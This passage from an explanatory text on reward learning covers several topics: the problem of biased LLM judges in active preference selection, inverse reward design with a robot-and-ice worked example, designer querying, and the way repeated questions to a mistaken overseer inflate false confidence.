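Picking the cases that a model is least sure about can backfire if the verdicts are biased. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. Suppose a judge slightly overrates long answers. If long answers in ordinary data are warm as often as they are curt, this bias has little effect on the weight that a reward model learns for warmth. But if the developer selects mostly pairs of a long, warm answer and a short, curt one, the judge's preference for length will inflate that weight.

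They tested several selection rules with verdicts from 17 AI judges and a smaller number of human choices from Chatbot Arena. They measured regret, which is how far the resulting policy is from one based on human preferences.

| How the developer picks comparisons | Regret (thousandths) |
|---|---|
| No new comparisons | 8.86 |
| Most uncertain pairs | 13.42 |
| Random pairs | 4.88 |
| Pairs chosen with the judge's bias in mind | 1.99 |

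Asking about the most uncertain pairs was worse than asking nothing. The differences were much smaller in predicting people's choices, where accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 58.3% across these four rows. The same thing could happen with an overseer who has a consistent leaning, but the remedy would be hard to copy. Du and colleagues used 8,575 comparisons labeled by both the judges and people to learn how the judges deviate from people, and a single overseer has no such reference.

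### Rewards that apply only where their author looked

Sometimes the overseer isn't available to answer. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose a way for an agent to recognize that a reward may not apply to a new situation. They treat a reward written by a designer as evidence about what the designer wants, and only in the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that

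P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V),

where V is how good the behavior produced by the stated reward would be in the training environment, judged by the true reward, and β is how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

A robot's designer sets a reward of −1 for each square of dirt and −3 for each square of grass. The designer tested the robot on maps without ice and didn't mention ice, so the stated reward for ice is 0. On a new map, one route crosses six squares of dirt, and the other crosses two squares of dirt and two of ice. A robot that takes the reward literally scores the routes −6 and −2 and goes over the ice.

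No route on the test maps crossed ice, so V is the same whatever ice is worth. The designer's choice therefore provides no information about ice's value, and the robot keeps its earlier assumptions. For example, it might have assumed that ice is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 per square.

| True value of an ice square | Dirt route | Ice route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −6 | −22 |
| 0 | −6 | −2 |
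| 10 | −6 | 18 |
| Average | −6 | −2 |
| Worst case | −6 | −22 |

Uncertainty alone doesn't change the robot's behavior, because the ice route still scores better on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the dirt route. This choice gives up 24 points if ice is actually valuable. They acknowledge that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold" if the designer had never mentioned one.

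The robot would do better here by asking than by being cautious. If it could ask what ice is worth before it set off, it would take the dirt route in the first case and the ice route in the other two. Its average score would be (−6 − 2 + 18)/3, or about 3.3, instead of −6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps where lava appeared only after the designer had written the reward. Their agent entered lava less often than one that optimized the reward as written, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. The agent had much more trouble avoiding lava when the reward depended on a classifier that recognized only familiar terrains, because it sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

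In another test, two sensors always agreed during training but gave conflicting readings on lava. The stated reward used only one of them, but a reward based on the other would have fitted just as well, so the cautious agent went to a target that both sensors recognized. Curtness and refunds always occurred together in the twenty replies, just as the two sensors always agreed in training. A reward model that used this method would treat a warm refund reply as risky, because the verdicts are consistent with either a large penalty for refunds or no penalty at all.

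Mindermann and colleagues replace some of this caution with questions. For example, Alice writes a reward for a program that books flights and forgets to penalize overnight ones, because the best flight in her test was a daytime one. The program then asks her to choose between two rewards, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and another that would book an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best flight available, but her choice of the $8 flight reveals a preference that her original reward left out. In tests with a simulated designer and 20 questions, this method chose better in new situations than inverse reward design without questions. Choosing questions by their expected information worked much better than choosing them at random.

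### When the overseer confirms the mistake

All of these methods depend on the person giving a useful answer. The EvalGen participants revised their criteria as they saw new outputs, so an overseer's answer about an invented case may be a first attempt at a standard. The developer may need to ask again later. Asking again also exposes slips, but not mistaken beliefs, because the overseer who believes in the 14-day refund limit will reject an invented refund on day 20 every time.

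Asking the overseer the same question again can make the developer more confident in a mistaken answer. If the developer assumes that each answer is independent and has a 90% chance of being right, every matching answer multiplies the odds by nine. Starting from even odds, three rejections raise the apparent probability that the reply is wrong to 99.9%. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that treating answers as independent in this way can make a system arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when reviewers share a lasting bias. A developer who allows a 5% chance that the overseer has the limit wrong should still allow about 5% after the third rejection, because the overseer would have rejected the reply each time whether or not the limit was right.

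Yang and colleagues study several reviewers, human or AI, and show when getting a new label can reveal more than checking the old one again. With one overseer, the new label comes from the same person, so it can repeat that person's systematic mistakes. Inverse reward design is also vulnerable to such mistakes, because its model of the designer doesn't include them.

Invented cases can also hide a consistent mistake from other checks. If the overseer's corrections include no late refunds, the models in an ensemble may score a refund on day 20 differently, which would alert the developer. Once the overseer has wrongly rejected several invented refunds, the models will all give the same wrong answer and the developer will no longer be alerted.

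When a verdict depends on a fact, the developer can instead ask the overseer about the fact, since someone else can check the answer. For example, an overseer who is asked "Would you approve this reply?" gives another rejection. If the developer asks "How many days do customers have to ask for a refund?" and the overseer says 14, the developer can compare that number with the company's policy.
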